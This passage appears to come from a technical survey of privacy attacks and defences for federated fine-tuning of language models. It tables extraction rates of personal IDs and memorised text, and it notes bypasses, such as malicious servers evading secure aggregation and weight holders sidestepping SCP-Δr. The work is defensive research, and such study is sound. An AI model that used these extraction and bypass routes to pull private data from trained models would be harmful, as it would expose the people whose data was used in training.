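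| Test | One unprotected model | CP-Δ | SCP-Δr | Text outside the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ten-digit IDs extracted, given a name | 73% | 15% | Under 0.1% | Near 0% |
| Average exposure of planted random words | 28 | 8.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Next token guessed from a true prefix, maths abstracts | 84% | 69% | 46% | 38% |

The protected model leaked almost nothing about the IDs and random words. For the maths abstracts, guesses were still eight percentage points better than for new text, so the model retained some trace of its training data.

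Accuracy on new text was slightly higher than the unprotected model's: 50% against 47% for maths abstracts, 39% against 37% for stories, and 72% against 67% for code. But the unprotected model had trained on only one half of the data. A single model trained on both halves would be a fairer comparison, and might do better. The owner must also run three models for every answer, the two tuned ones and the base, although they can run in parallel.

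SCP-Δr works only while the owner controls the answers. Someone who downloads the weights can query the two tuned models separately and avoid the protection.

### Matching defences to adversaries

Two of the defences in the table, secure aggregation and TriShield, are aimed at servers. Malicious servers can get round secure aggregation by sending different clients different models, and TriShield's tests used a stand-in for the real attack. "Guarantee" means a limit set by ε and δ, and "untested" means the studies above report no result for that combination.

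| Defence | Passive server | Malicious server | Fellow client | Holder of a released adapter | User with prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping and noise by each client | Guarantee; similar noise stopped UTR | Guarantee; untested against MineGrad | Guarantee; untested | Guarantee; membership attacks near chance | Guarantee; extraction untested |
| Clipping and noise by the server | None | None | Guarantee; untested | Guarantee; membership attacks near chance | Guarantee; extraction untested |
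| Gradient pruning | Weak against UTR below 99.9% | No effect on MineGrad at 99% | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Larger batches | Often weaken attacks; no guarantee | Weaken MineGrad; no guarantee | Untested | Untested | No clear effect in one test |
| Secure aggregation | Hides single updates, but their sum can leak | Bypassed | None for the averaged adapter | None | None |
| SHE-LoRA | Stopped DAGER at batch sizes of 8 and 16; adapted attacks untested | Untested | None for the averaged adapter | None | None |
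| TriShield | Untested | Tested only on a stand-in | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| SCP-Δr | None | None | None | None | Conditional limit on each answer; strong test results |
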